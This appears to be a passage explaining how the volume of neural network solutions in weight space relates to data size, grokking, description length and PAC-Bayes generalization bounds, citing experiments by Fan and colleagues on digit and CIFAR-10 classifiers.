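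There were exceptions. For points on a spiral and for modular arithmetic, networks trained on enough data sometimes had less volume than those trained on even more. Fan and colleagues point out that a kind of solution can be easy to find because it occupies many regions, even if each is small. This might also explain how local volume can shrink during grokking even though *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* reports that generalizing weights have an especially large total volume in networks that grok.

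A description-length view predicts the main result, because more data can justify a longer description. Suppose one function takes 150 bits to describe and classifies 68 percent of digits correctly, while another takes 5,000 bits and classifies 98 percent correctly. If both fit the first 60 examples, neither needs any corrections, so the shorter function gives the shorter message. On further examples, the first function needs about 1.9 bits of corrections per digit and the second about 0.2, assuming that errors are spread evenly over the wrong answers. After about 2,800 more examples, the second function's shorter corrections make up for its longer description, and it gives the shorter total message.

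Researchers cannot use raw volume to compare generalization across datasets, because the PAC-Bayes bound divides the code length by the number of examples. A network trained on more data can therefore have a longer code but a smaller upper bound on its error. In Fan and colleagues' digit classifier, the code grew by a fixed amount with every tenfold increase in data. This is much slower than the growth of the data, so the number of bits per example eventually falls.

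Comparisons on a single dataset are more informative. When Fan and colleagues kept the data fixed and changed only the training method, solutions with more volume tended to generalize better. Smaller batches increased volume and accuracy, as did sharpness-aware minimization, a variant of gradient descent that lowers the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights. These gains in accuracy were small compared with those from more data. For a simple CIFAR-10 classifier, using all the training images instead of a thousandth of them raised accuracy from 19.7 to 52.8 percent.
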